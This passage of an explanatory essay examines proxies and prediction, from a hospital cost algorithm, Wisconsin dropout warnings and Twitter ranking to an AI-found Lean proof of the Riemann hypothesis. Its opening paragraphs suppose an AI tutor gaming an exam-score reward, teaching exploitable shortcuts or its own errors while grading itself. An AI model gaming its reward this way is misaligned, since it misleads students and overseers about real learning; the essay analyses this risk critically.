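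Michie's criterion looks like a better target, because it depends on what people can do afterwards and not on whether an explanation pleases them. But a test score is also a proxy, since it measures only some results of understanding. Suppose a system were rewarded whenever its students did well on the ordered-list questions from the circuit study. It could teach them to always test the middle item, which is the best choice in any ordered list. In a branching circuit, however, testing the middle of the diagram might only separate one possible fault from the other seven, which gives 0.54 bits of information when a better test would give 1. Adding circuits to the exam would fix this gap, but the system would still not be rewarded for teaching anything the exam omits, and by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument it might sacrifice those things for higher marks.

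Testing whether people have learned also requires knowing the right answers. Anyone can check the answers to the ordered-list questions, but the answers to the grandmasters' puzzles came from AlphaZero. If the same system both taught people and graded their answers, it could teach them its own mistakes and still get a perfect score. This is close to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

Developers can still use tests of understanding to evaluate a system if they keep the tests out of its training, just as researchers hold back test data when they fit a predictive model. They also have to be careful when choosing between finished systems. Suppose a company tests 20 equally good versions of a tutor, each on a different group of students, and chance typically moves a group's average by about 5 points. The best-scoring version will on average appear about 9 points better than it is. The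 advantage would probably disappear if the company retested that version with new students and new questions.

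## Predictive systems in hospitals, schools and social media

A company can retest a tutor because it controls which students use which version. Hospitals and schools already use predictions to make decisions about millions of people, often without setting up a similar comparison. Social media companies compare versions of their ranking systems, but mainly to find which ones keep users coming back. Outside researchers studying these systems' other effects have often had to infer them from records or collect data from users.

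### A health algorithm that predicted costs

Many American health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments, to patients with complicated illnesses. This help is expensive, so they use software to choose who gets it. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used commercial algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to give each patient a risk score. The hospital in the study automatically selected patients whose scores were at or above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

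The team could see the algorithm's inputs, scores and objective as well as patients' medical records, which outsiders rarely can. They compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as white. The algorithm did not use race as an input.

| Patients with similar risk scores | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
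| Average cost the following year, in the top 5 percent of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic illnesses, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The scores predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, and their diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney disease were more severe.

The gap arose because the algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care, which its makers used as a proxy for medical need. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year because they received less of it. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including poor transport, distrust of the health system and doctors' biases. Even an algorithm that predicted costs perfectly would tend to rank a Black patient below an equally sick white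 one. As in the inversion problem, comparing the predictions with the recorded costs could not reveal the fault.

To estimate how this affected patients, the team simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the hospital's cut-off for automatic selection with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation measured need by counting chronic illnesses, which is also a proxy, but the differences in blood pressure and other test results support the same conclusion.

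The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of chronic illnesses. This reduced the bias by 84 percent according to the paper, as quoted in the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, or by 86 percent according to Chicago Booth. Predicting costs more accurately would not have removed the bias, but changing the target removed most of it.

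Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reports that, after the study appeared, New York's regulators called on Optum, the UnitedHealth company behind the algorithm, to stop using it or provide evidence against the findings. Neither this demand nor Optum's work with the researchers shows whether hospitals now use a corrected version.

The audit also can't show whether the extra help improved anyone's health. Health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, but more appointments may do little for some very ill patients.

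### Accurate warnings about school dropouts

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran a system that estimated each student's chance of finishing high school on time. It used more than 40 facts about students in grades 5 to 8 and their schools, including test scores, race and family income. Twice a year, schools received a list that marked each student green, yellow or red for low, moderate or high risk, as described in The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023).

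*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the forecasts for about 215,000 eighth-graders with whether they graduated on time. Nearly 97 percent of the students rated low-risk did, compared with 83 percent of those rated moderate-risk and less than 70 percent of those rated high-risk. The system scored 0.80 on the measure used in the pneumonia project.

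However, the scores were too pessimistic for everyone, and more so for white students. Among students whose real chance of graduating was 80 percent, white students scored around 0.35 and non-white students closer to 0.6. A school that helped the students with the lowest scores first would therefore have helped white students before non-white students who were equally at risk.

The team tested whether the warnings helped by comparing students on either side of the line between the high-risk and moderate-risk labels. The department set a cut-off of 0.785 and allowed a margin of error of about 0.03 around each score. It labelled students high-risk if their score plus the margin was below the cut-off, so a student scoring 0.754 was high-risk and one scoring 0.756 was moderate-risk. Students with such similar scores should have had almost the same chance of graduating, so a sudden difference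 in graduation rates at the line would probably be an effect of the label.

For students within 0.01 of the line, Perdomo and colleagues fitted the equation

G = α + τH + γd + βdH

G is 1 if the student graduated on time and 0 if not, H is 1 for a high-risk label and 0 for a moderate one, and d is the distance from the line. The terms with γ and β let graduation rise or fall with the score, at different rates on each side, and τ is the remaining jump at the line. The team used the same method to estimate the effect of moving from low to moderate risk.

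| Change of label | Estimated change in on-time graduation | 95% confidence interval | Students near the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to 7.1 | 2,746 |
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to 11.6 | 1,888 |

A gain of 4.8 points would be valuable, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are also compatible with no gain or a small loss. The study had too few students near the line to tell whether the labels had an effect. With four times as many students and the same estimate, the interval would have run from about 1.4 to 8.2 points, which excludes zero.

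Even a clear jump would not show whether the system raised Wisconsin's graduation rate. If counsellors gave more time to students marked red and less to those marked yellow, the gap between the two groups could widen without more students graduating overall. The comparison also gives little information about students far from the line, including those most likely to drop out.

Randomised trials avoid these problems, but the trials of similar systems have been short. Perdomo and colleagues describe one in which about half of 73 schools received a warning system. After a year, these schools had slightly less chronic absence than the others, but the trial found no effect on other measures, such as suspensions and low grades. A second trial, in 41 schools over two years, had similar results.

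### Knowing who is at risk and knowing what would help

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed individual forecasts. They trained one model on all the available facts and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as size, spending and local income. They tested both on about 40,000 students and looked at the 11 percent whom each model put at highest risk, roughly the share that Wisconsin labelled high-risk.

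Of the students chosen with individual information, 61 percent graduated on time, compared with 68 percent of those chosen with school-level information. The individual model was more accurate, but the difference may not matter for deciding whom to help. If some form of help raised each student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, giving it to 1,000 students from either group would produce about 50 more graduates.

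This argument assumes that the help works equally well in both groups, which the study could not test. The students chosen according to their school had better attendance and test scores, so they may have been easier to help. However, this method misses struggling students in successful districts. For about 10 percent of the test students, the individual model predicted less than a 90 percent chance of graduating, but the school-level model did not put them in its high-risk group.

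The finding also depends on how divided Wisconsin's schools are. Five of its more than 500 high schools produce 10 percent of the state's dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying the result to places as different as New York City. Where the finding holds, information about schools has a practical advantage because it directs attention to remedies, such as smaller classes, that no student can receive alone. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that it offers "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes." Perdomo and colleagues kept their main conclusions in the version they published in June 2025.

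A forecast of which students will drop out doesn't show what would help them. Suppose two students each have a 60 percent chance of graduating, one because she is behind in mathematics and the other because he has a long journey and often misses school. Tutoring would raise her chance to 75 percent and do nothing for him, while free transport would do the reverse. A model that estimated their chances perfectly would give both students the same score. Tutoring both would add 0.15 graduates on average, while tutoring her and giving him free transport would add 0.30.

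*On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) treats this as a question of diagnosis and asks when predicting an outcome helps someone choose an action for a particular person. Wisconsin recommended that schools attend to high-risk students first, but according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department gave schools no prescriptive guidelines on how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what they did. The estimated gain of 4.8 points is therefore an average over whatever schools did, which may have included tutoring, counselling or nothing. Even if the gain is real, another state could not tell from these data which kind of help to copy.

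### What Twitter's ranking promoted

A social media company's difficulty is choosing what to predict, rather than what to do with the prediction, since it only has to decide which posts to show. In 2023 Twitter, now called X, ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a post or linger on it for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content...* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this ranking gave users what they said they wanted.

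In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. Users then answered questions about all the tweets, which were mixed together in random order. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and main analyses in advance.

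| Measure | Ranked tweets compared with recent tweets, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards a political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Whether the reader wanted such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Whether the reader wanted such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would mean that the average ranked tweet was rated higher for anger than about 68 percent of the recent ones.

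In Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the site with its ranking algorithm than without it, so the algorithm was doing well at its objective. But users only slightly preferred the tweets it chose, and they liked its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen without it. Both sets of tweets depended partly on whom users followed, so that choice can't fully explain the result.

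The researchers then tried ranking by what users said they wanted. They scored each of a user's roughly 20 tweets 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten. The new list was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's. But almost all the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The new ranking may therefore have made the feed more one-sided, by showing users more of what they already believed.

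A small change reduced this side effect. Many tweets had equal scores, and the first version chose among them at random. When the team instead broke these ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other side, hostile content fell sharply and users did not see more from their own side. This version relied on someone's judgement that hostility was bad, which did not come from users' answers.

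All these lists came from a pool of about 20 tweets per user, half of them chosen by the engagement ranking. A platform with millions of tweets might find polite ones from the other political side that people would be glad to read. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall. Stated preferences are still a proxy for what people want, since someone may ask for serious news because it sounds respectable.

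The audit measured feelings straight after reading, so it can't show how the ranking affects people over months or years. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that changed the ranking for up to three months and found no significant effect on users' hostility towards the other side. But those experiments could not show what would happen if a platform changed its ranking for everyone. Writers might then stop producing angry posts because they no longer got attention.

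### The case against predictive optimisation

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) makes a general case against "predictive optimization", the common practice of using machine learning to predict people's futures and making decisions about them based on those predictions. One of its examples is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant awaiting trial will commit another crime.

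Developers sell these systems as accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and other documents, and argue that the same flaws recur across many applications, cancel out the promised benefits, and can rarely be fixed with better technology. They conclude that people should consider any such system illegitimate by default unless its developer can explain how it avoids these flaws. The team's post *AI cannot predict the future* offers 27 questions that developers and critics can use to check whether a system does so.

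The health algorithm and the Wisconsin warnings both support putting the burden of proof on developers. Both were accurate by the usual test, but the algorithm directed help away from sicker patients, and after a decade nobody could say with confidence that the warnings had raised graduation rates.

The argument is weaker as a reason to abandon prediction. An audit can show that an algorithm is biased or ineffective, but it can't by itself show that people would make better decisions without it. Someone still has to decide which patients get a nurse and which defendants wait for trial in jail, so a fair evaluation has to compare the algorithm with whatever would replace it.

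### When a prediction is enough

Some decisions require only a good forecast. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella with someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought. The person considering the dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain, while the person with the umbrella only needs to know how likely rain is. If carrying an umbrella is as bad as losing $1 and getting wet is as bad as losing $5, it makes sense to take one whenever the chance of rain is above 20 percent.

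Kleinberg and colleagues express the difference as

dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X)

Here X is the action, Y is the outcome, such as rain, and π is the payoff. The first term on the right is the action's direct effect on the payoff. It depends on Y, so estimating it requires predicting Y. The second term is the effect of changing the outcome, so estimating it requires knowledge of causes. An umbrella doesn't change the weather, so the second term is zero. A rain dance is useful only if it changes the weather, so the first term is zero.

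Their main example is hip and knee replacement. The operation is painful and recovery takes months, so it does little good for someone who will soon die of something else. The team used the records of 98,090 older Americans who had the operation in 2010, fitting a model to two-thirds and testing it on the rest. The model predicted deaths between one and twelve months after surgery. The team left out the first month because the operation itself might have caused deaths in that time. About 4 percent of all patients died in the period studied, compared with 24 percent of the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk.

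In a simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues reassigned the operations of that highest-risk tenth to eligible patients at medium risk. Doing this across Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived, or nearly four for every futile operation avoided. People can use the forecast to weigh this trade-off, but they still have to decide whether to accept it.

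Joint replacement is close to the umbrella case because doctors already know what the operation does for people who survive. The pneumonia example differs because sending patients home would change their predicted chance of dying. School warnings are further still from the umbrella case because they are meant to change the outcome they predict.

In *Machine Learning in Public Health and the Prediction-Intervention Gap*, Grote and Buchholz offer what they call a modest defence of purely predictive models. They think such models are useful only for narrow, routine tasks, and work best when people already know the right intervention. An alarm in an intensive care unit that predicts circulatory failure meets both conditions, because the equipment and procedures are stable and doctors know how to respond. Google Flu Trends estimated flu cases from internet searches, but search behaviour was not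 stable. When news coverage in 2013 prompted healthy people to search for flu, the system greatly overestimated the number of cases.

Grote and Buchholz also point out that insisting on causal evidence has drawbacks. Large randomised trials are slow and expensive, and the statistical alternatives often rely on assumptions that real data don't meet.

Both sides of this dispute use decisions about jail before trial as a leading example. Grote and Buchholz describe a study of 758,027 people arrested in New York City, published by Kleinberg and others in 2018. Judges had released about half of the defendants whom a model placed in the riskiest 1 percent. The study estimated that strict judges who followed the model could have reduced crime by the same amount while jailing half as many people.

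Detention prevents someone from committing crimes outside jail, so its effect on that outcome is known. But nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers had to estimate it. The decision is a pure prediction problem only if new crimes are all that matters, and a judge might also care whether a defendant will lose a job or a home while waiting for trial. Wang and colleagues' demand for justification therefore still applies, even if the model predicts crime better than judges do.

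A predictive model can also help people understand decisions that humans make. Grote and Buchholz examine a 2022 study by Mullainathan and Obermeyer, who used 250,000 emergency visits to one hospital to predict which patients would test positive for a heart attack. They compared the predictions with doctors' choices and patients' later health, and found that doctors tested too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones. Doctors seemed to give too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain.

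The study found that doctors who tested less cut back on high-risk patients as well as low-risk ones. Paying doctors to test less could therefore leave more heart attacks undiagnosed, although the policy is popular and many economists attribute wasteful testing to payment schemes that reward doctors for each test. Grote and Buchholz think the model is much less helpful for designing a better policy, because its decision rule is too complicated to turn into simple guidance and the study doesn't explain why doctors rely so heavily on certain symptoms. They think doctors would most likely consult the model when deciding whom to test, but it remains unclear when a doctor who can see the patient should overrule it.

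## How research changes when AI supplies the answers

Scientists have to decide whether they want predictions or explanations from a model, as do the economists and doctors who might use the heart attack model. Scientists' papers and working habits give some evidence of which they choose and what effects the choice has.

### Counting methods in 4.9 million papers

Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026), in *From inference to prediction*, looked for signs that Breiman's preference for whatever predicts best has spread through the sciences. They searched titles and abstracts in OpenAlex, a database of research papers, for 255 machine learning terms and found at least one in 4,945,090 publications from 1990 to 2025.

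The team labelled each technique by its purpose. Inference techniques, which people use to understand the mechanism behind the data, included linear regression, logistic regression and principal component analysis, which summarises many variables in a few. Prediction techniques included neural networks and methods that combine many simple models.

Logistic regression was the most common technique over the whole period, appearing in 11 percent of the papers, compared with 4 percent for deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. But both kinds of regression have made up a falling share of machine learning papers since 2016, while deep learning has grown quickly in every domain. Méndez Isla and colleagues conclude that prediction is displacing inference even in health and social science, where researchers have traditionally wanted models that people can interpret.

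Labeling a technique "inference" or "prediction" doesn't establish a model's purpose, because people use the same technique for different purposes. Logistic regression would count as inference, but the pneumonia project used it to predict deaths and Goodfire used it to predict Alzheimer's disease. Lemos and colleagues trained a neural network, which would count as prediction, to recover Newton's law.

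The study's measure of decline is also easy to misread. It divides the growth of a technique's share of machine learning papers by the growth of all papers in the domain. Suppose health papers using logistic regression increase by 10 percent, machine learning papers by 20 percent, and all health papers by 5 percent in one year. The technique's share is multiplied by 1.10/1.20, or about 0.92, and dividing that by 1.05 gives 0.87. Méndez Isla and colleagues interpret any value below 1 as slower growth than the domain's, but in this example papers using logistic regression grew twice as fast as health papers overall. Regression may therefore have lost share to deep learning within machine learning without becoming rarer in science as a whole.

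The results for social science also depend on the comparison. Regression's share held steady or rose slightly when the team compared the years up to 2015 with later years, but fell in the yearly figures.

The study gives better evidence of a change in who controls the models. Between 2015 and 2021, most of the growth in deep learning came from networks that researchers could train on their own data and describe in a methods section. Since 2022, the use of large language models has grown fastest. A researcher who uses a commercial one controls only the prompt, while a company holds the training data and can change the model at any time, so another team may be unable to repeat the work. The evidence for this change in control doesn't depend on the labels, though some of the papers that mention ChatGPT study it rather than use it as a research tool.

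Someone would have to read a sample of the papers to find out what researchers wanted from their models. Researchers who report how strongly each factor affects an outcome have a different aim from those who report only accuracy on new cases, whichever technique they use.

### Whether AI narrows what scientists study

Methods that need a lot of data may also affect which subjects scientists choose. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. They used a language model to identify 310,957 papers (0.75 percent) that used AI. Their list of AI methods includes logistic regression and principal component analysis, which Méndez Isla and colleagues counted as inference.

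The team converted each paper's title and abstract into 768 numbers, chosen so that papers on similar subjects have similar numbers. These act as coordinates, so a group of papers has a centre, c, and the team measured how far the most distant paper was from it:

knowledge extent = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

Here pᵢ is the position of paper i. In repeated samples, the median extent was 4.63 percent smaller for AI papers than for others. The gap appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited each other 22 percent less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests fewer of them were building on each other's work.

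Hao and colleagues found that the supply of data seemed to explain much of where scientists used AI, while a topic's earlier impact and funding priority explained almost none of it. They worry that scientists will neglect questions for which data are necessarily scarce, such as the origins of natural phenomena. Individual scientists have strong reasons to choose topics with plentiful data, since those who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who did not.

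However, a gap between two groups of papers doesn't show that science as a whole covers a narrower range of topics. If scientists wrote the AI papers in addition to everything they would have written anyway, the total range could not shrink, even if the new papers clustered closely. It would shrink only if they gave up other subjects, which is plausible given the rewards, but the team didn't measure this. Papers that share a method also tend to share vocabulary, so papers that used electron microscopes might cluster too. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish the causal link between using AI and scientific impact.

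### More ideas than scientists can test

Published papers also appear long after the decisions behind them. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, asked 637 scientists in the United States and Britain directly how AI had changed their work. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. About 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection, according to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Hall adds that the scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Google, which sells AI systems, led the study with its subsidiary Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech.

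The survey's best-known result is that AI saves scientists nearly seven hours a week. According to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), this average covers only those who reported a net saving. Nearly half of these scientists spent more than a quarter of the time they saved on checking AI outputs, which would be more than an hour and three-quarters for someone who saved seven hours.

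A growing backlog of ideas can help a laboratory. Suppose it can run 10 experiments a month, and AI raises the number of ideas worth testing each month from 10 to 30. The backlog grows by 240 ideas a year, but the laboratory can now test the most promising third of its ideas. Whether it gains depends on how good the extra ideas are and how well it chooses. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in an interview for *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the team had not looked at the quality of the hypotheses.

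Gamble reports that about half of the scientists said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, though most also said it had broadened research agendas. A laboratory that picked the ideas most likely to be right would often learn little from testing them. By the formula from the circuit experiments, an experiment with a 95 percent chance of confirming a hypothesis provides about 0.29 bits of information, while one with an even chance provides 1 bit.

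Scientists also let AI suggest what to study. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Scientists exploring possible directions often asked the model to propose something to investigate. Those developing a specific question usually supplied the idea themselves and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. On average, scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. They didn't necessarily accept the other answers on trust, since they may have checked them outside the chat.

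Checking an answer takes much more work in some fields than in others. Codreanu told Hall that to check a prediction about what a protein does, someone has to make the protein and test it in a living system. Checking a mathematical proof only requires confirming that it follows formal rules.

### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel confirms that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier results. The exact objective of an AI system that searches for such proofs is to produce text that the kernel accepts as a proof of a given statement. The system can meet this objective even if no one understands the proof.

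The most famous result of this kind so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

At s = 2, for example, the sum is about 1.645. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) shows how Leonhard Euler rewrote the sum as a product with one factor for each prime number, so the function contains information about the primes. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that every point where the function equals zero has a real part of 1/2, apart from a set of zeros that mathematicians already understood.

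These zeros determine how irregularly the primes are spread. A zero with real part β makes the number of primes below x fluctuate around its expected value by roughly x to the power β, ignoring smaller factors. For primes below a trillion, a zero with real part 0.5 produces fluctuations on the scale of a million, and one with real part 0.6 would produce fluctuations about 16 times as large. The hypothesis rules out zeros with real part greater than 0.5.

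On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026), he published a four-page note and the Lean code but no paper. The code, about 17 million lines long, also proves a more general hypothesis about a family of related functions. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

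Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had listed four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof, which Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises:

- Does the formal statement mean the same as the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the theorem as stated?
- Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

Computers can largely answer the last three questions. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel, written independently by other programmers, checked the 1,484,729 declarations behind the theorems and found no errors. A person still has to judge the meaning, but only needs to read the statement, which is far shorter than the proof. Lean's mathematical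 library already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean community confirmed on 21 November that the code proved that statement.

On the day Alpöge announced his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Mathematicians could read Masullo's argument, but they could not rely on it as they could on Alpöge's, which was barely readable.

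*Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the length of Alpöge's proof as 60,000 pages. Someone who read 50 pages a day would need more than three years to finish it. Alpöge first said that a written version would take more than 250,000 pages, but later called this figure a joke. He wrote of the proof, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end."

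One would expect a proof this long from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument about omitted attributes. Shortening and explaining the proof would have taken effort, and the kernel accepts a long, obscure proof as readily as a short, clear one. Leaving length and clarity out of the check did not affect the result's correctness, because the kernel still checks that the proof is valid.

### What people have learned from the proof

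Mathematicians began trying to explain the proof almost at once. On 22 November, two days after the announcement, Rubinstein released a 265-page draft guide he had written with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The guide derives the hypothesis from a main inequality, which bounds a weighted sum over powers of primes, and two further estimates.

In outline, the argument shows that a zero in the wrong place, such as one with a real part of 0.6, would make certain sums over primes fluctuate more than such a limit allows. One difficulty is that the zero's effect might cancel out in the particular sum under study. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) uses a tool called a quadratic large sieve to find a version of the sum in which the effect does not cancel out.

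Within two weeks, mathematicians had two readable accounts of why a strong enough estimate would prove the Riemann hypothesis, but neither fully explains why the estimate is true. Rubinstein's guide breaks the main inequality into thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. Holtz gives a short derivation but leaves out the proof of a central arithmetic bound.

Progress was still quick. Rubinstein's page lists a shortened proof from 25 November, five days after the original, and Holtz also credits a simplification by Sernau. Many people want explanations. When the number theorist Jack Thorne gave a talk on the proof at Cambridge, the lecture theatre was packed, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

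AI systems are helping to write some of the explanations. The AI model Fable 5.2 wrote the guide to the hypothesis at Dunn's request, including a chapter on the proof, and the guide appears under Dunn's name. A correct Lean proof doesn't guarantee that such explanations are right. OpenAI released both a written proof and a Lean proof of its result about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. According to Torres's summary, an October paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the two proofs did not correspond. The Lean check therefore supported the theorem but not the written argument, which is what most people would read to understand the theorem.

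Researchers digested another AI result of 2026 much faster. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of many variables to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve up to three of them. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that the time needed to solve 3-SAT in the worst case must grow exponentially with the number of variables. If each extra variable multiplied the time by 1.3, for instance, 100 extra variables would multiply it by about 250 billion. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October with a proof in Lean. Lance Fortnow reported that month, in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, that researchers had posted simpler proofs within days.

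The subjects may explain part of the difference. Refuting the hypothesis only requires finding a fast enough algorithm and showing that it works, and people can study an algorithm by trying it on small examples. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, says the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Few people know all of it, so even a well-written version would be hard to follow. Two cases can't show which kind is typical, but they show that a proof found by AI need not stay obscure for long.

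### What mathematicians want from a proof

A theorem can be useful to people who don't understand its proof. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers, which runs a short calculation with each of a series of trial numbers. If the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, trial numbers up to 2(ln n)² are always enough to detect a number n that isn't prime. For a 100-digit number, this means at most about 106,000 calculations. The hypothesis was proved in November 2026, so the guarantee no longer depends on an assumption. Programmers already had other reliable tests, so the practical gain is small, but many other theorems in number theory rested on the same assumption.

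Relying on an AI's result without asking where it came from resembles using a model for prediction. Many mathematicians also want an explanation. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something people can understand, share and gain insight from. They point out that for most of history, anyone who proved a new theorem had to grasp the ideas that made it true. Other mathematicians could then use those ideas elsewhere.

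De Toffoli and Duede also value proof because it lets people check a result for themselves instead of taking someone's word for it. This objection to the Riemann proof is weaker than it may seem. Rubinstein published the scripts for his checks so that anyone with enough computing power can repeat them without having to trust Alpöge, though they still have to trust the software and hardware. De Toffoli and Duede also accept that ordinary proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes, and that mathematicians rely on each other's work outside their own specialities. Their point about ideas is stronger, because someone who reruns the checks learns nothing that would help with another problem.

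In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson distinguish a proof's correctness from its epistemic value. A proof is correct, in their sense, if someone could translate it into a formal system. Its epistemic value is how well it plays the roles that proofs play, and should play, in mathematical practice. They argue that correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for this value. For instance, a flawed proof might introduce a method that other people repair and use for decades, while a correct one might consist of millions of lines that nobody reads.

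The mathematician David Bessis opens *The fall of the theorem economy*, an essay on AI, with a quotation from the geometer William Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Bessis says his own best theorem is one he never wrote down. It came to him in Lausanne while he was preparing his last invited conference talk, and he had room only for an informal remark at the bottom of the final slide. He had already left academia to found a machine learning company and was too busy to publish a proof. The story suggests how much of mathematics happens in people's heads, but nobody else can check or learn from an unwritten proof.

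Some of the worry is about money and careers. Collas (2026) describes proofs as the residue of mathematics and shared understanding as its real product. AI is pushing the cost of producing proofs towards zero, and Collas asks whether anyone will keep funding the slow work that produces understanding. A university that judges its mathematicians by the theorems they prove is using theorems as a proxy for understanding. The proxy worked fairly well while people had to understand a theorem to prove it, but AI weakens that connection.

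Replacing the proxy with a better one would be difficult. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, agrees that people ultimately look to mathematics for understanding, but philosophers disagree about what understanding is. An essay in Boston Review contrasts two recent accounts. In one, understanding a proof means reconstructing the plan behind it, and in the other it means having the abilities needed to reason successfully. To train an AI system to produce understanding, a developer would have to choose between such accounts and then find a way to score the result.

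### Making AI proofs easier to understand

Stan Letovsky, who wrote a doctoral thesis in the 1980s on how people understand computer programs, proposes in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026) that computers could search among equivalent versions of a proof for one that is easier to follow. Letovsky suggests scoring each version by its length when it can use a shared library of definitions and theorems that mathematicians already know. For example, a 40-line argument that appears 1,000 times in a proof takes up 40,000 lines. Stating it once as a lemma and citing it in one line each time would reduce that to 1,040.

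The example also suggests why a shorter proof might teach more. A lemma that appears 1,000 times is probably an important idea, and giving it a name makes it easier to notice and use elsewhere. *Compression is all you need*, a March 2026 paper that Letovsky mentions, develops a theory of mathematics in which interesting theorems are those that do most to compress the rest.

But length is another proxy, and a program that minimised it could pack a proof into a few lines of dense notation or move the difficulty into new definitions that people would have to learn. The Island Game only partly supports Letovsky's emphasis on size, since even its shortest rule had no clear benefit. Letovsky accepts that other criteria may exist and that comprehensibility may not be the same as insight.

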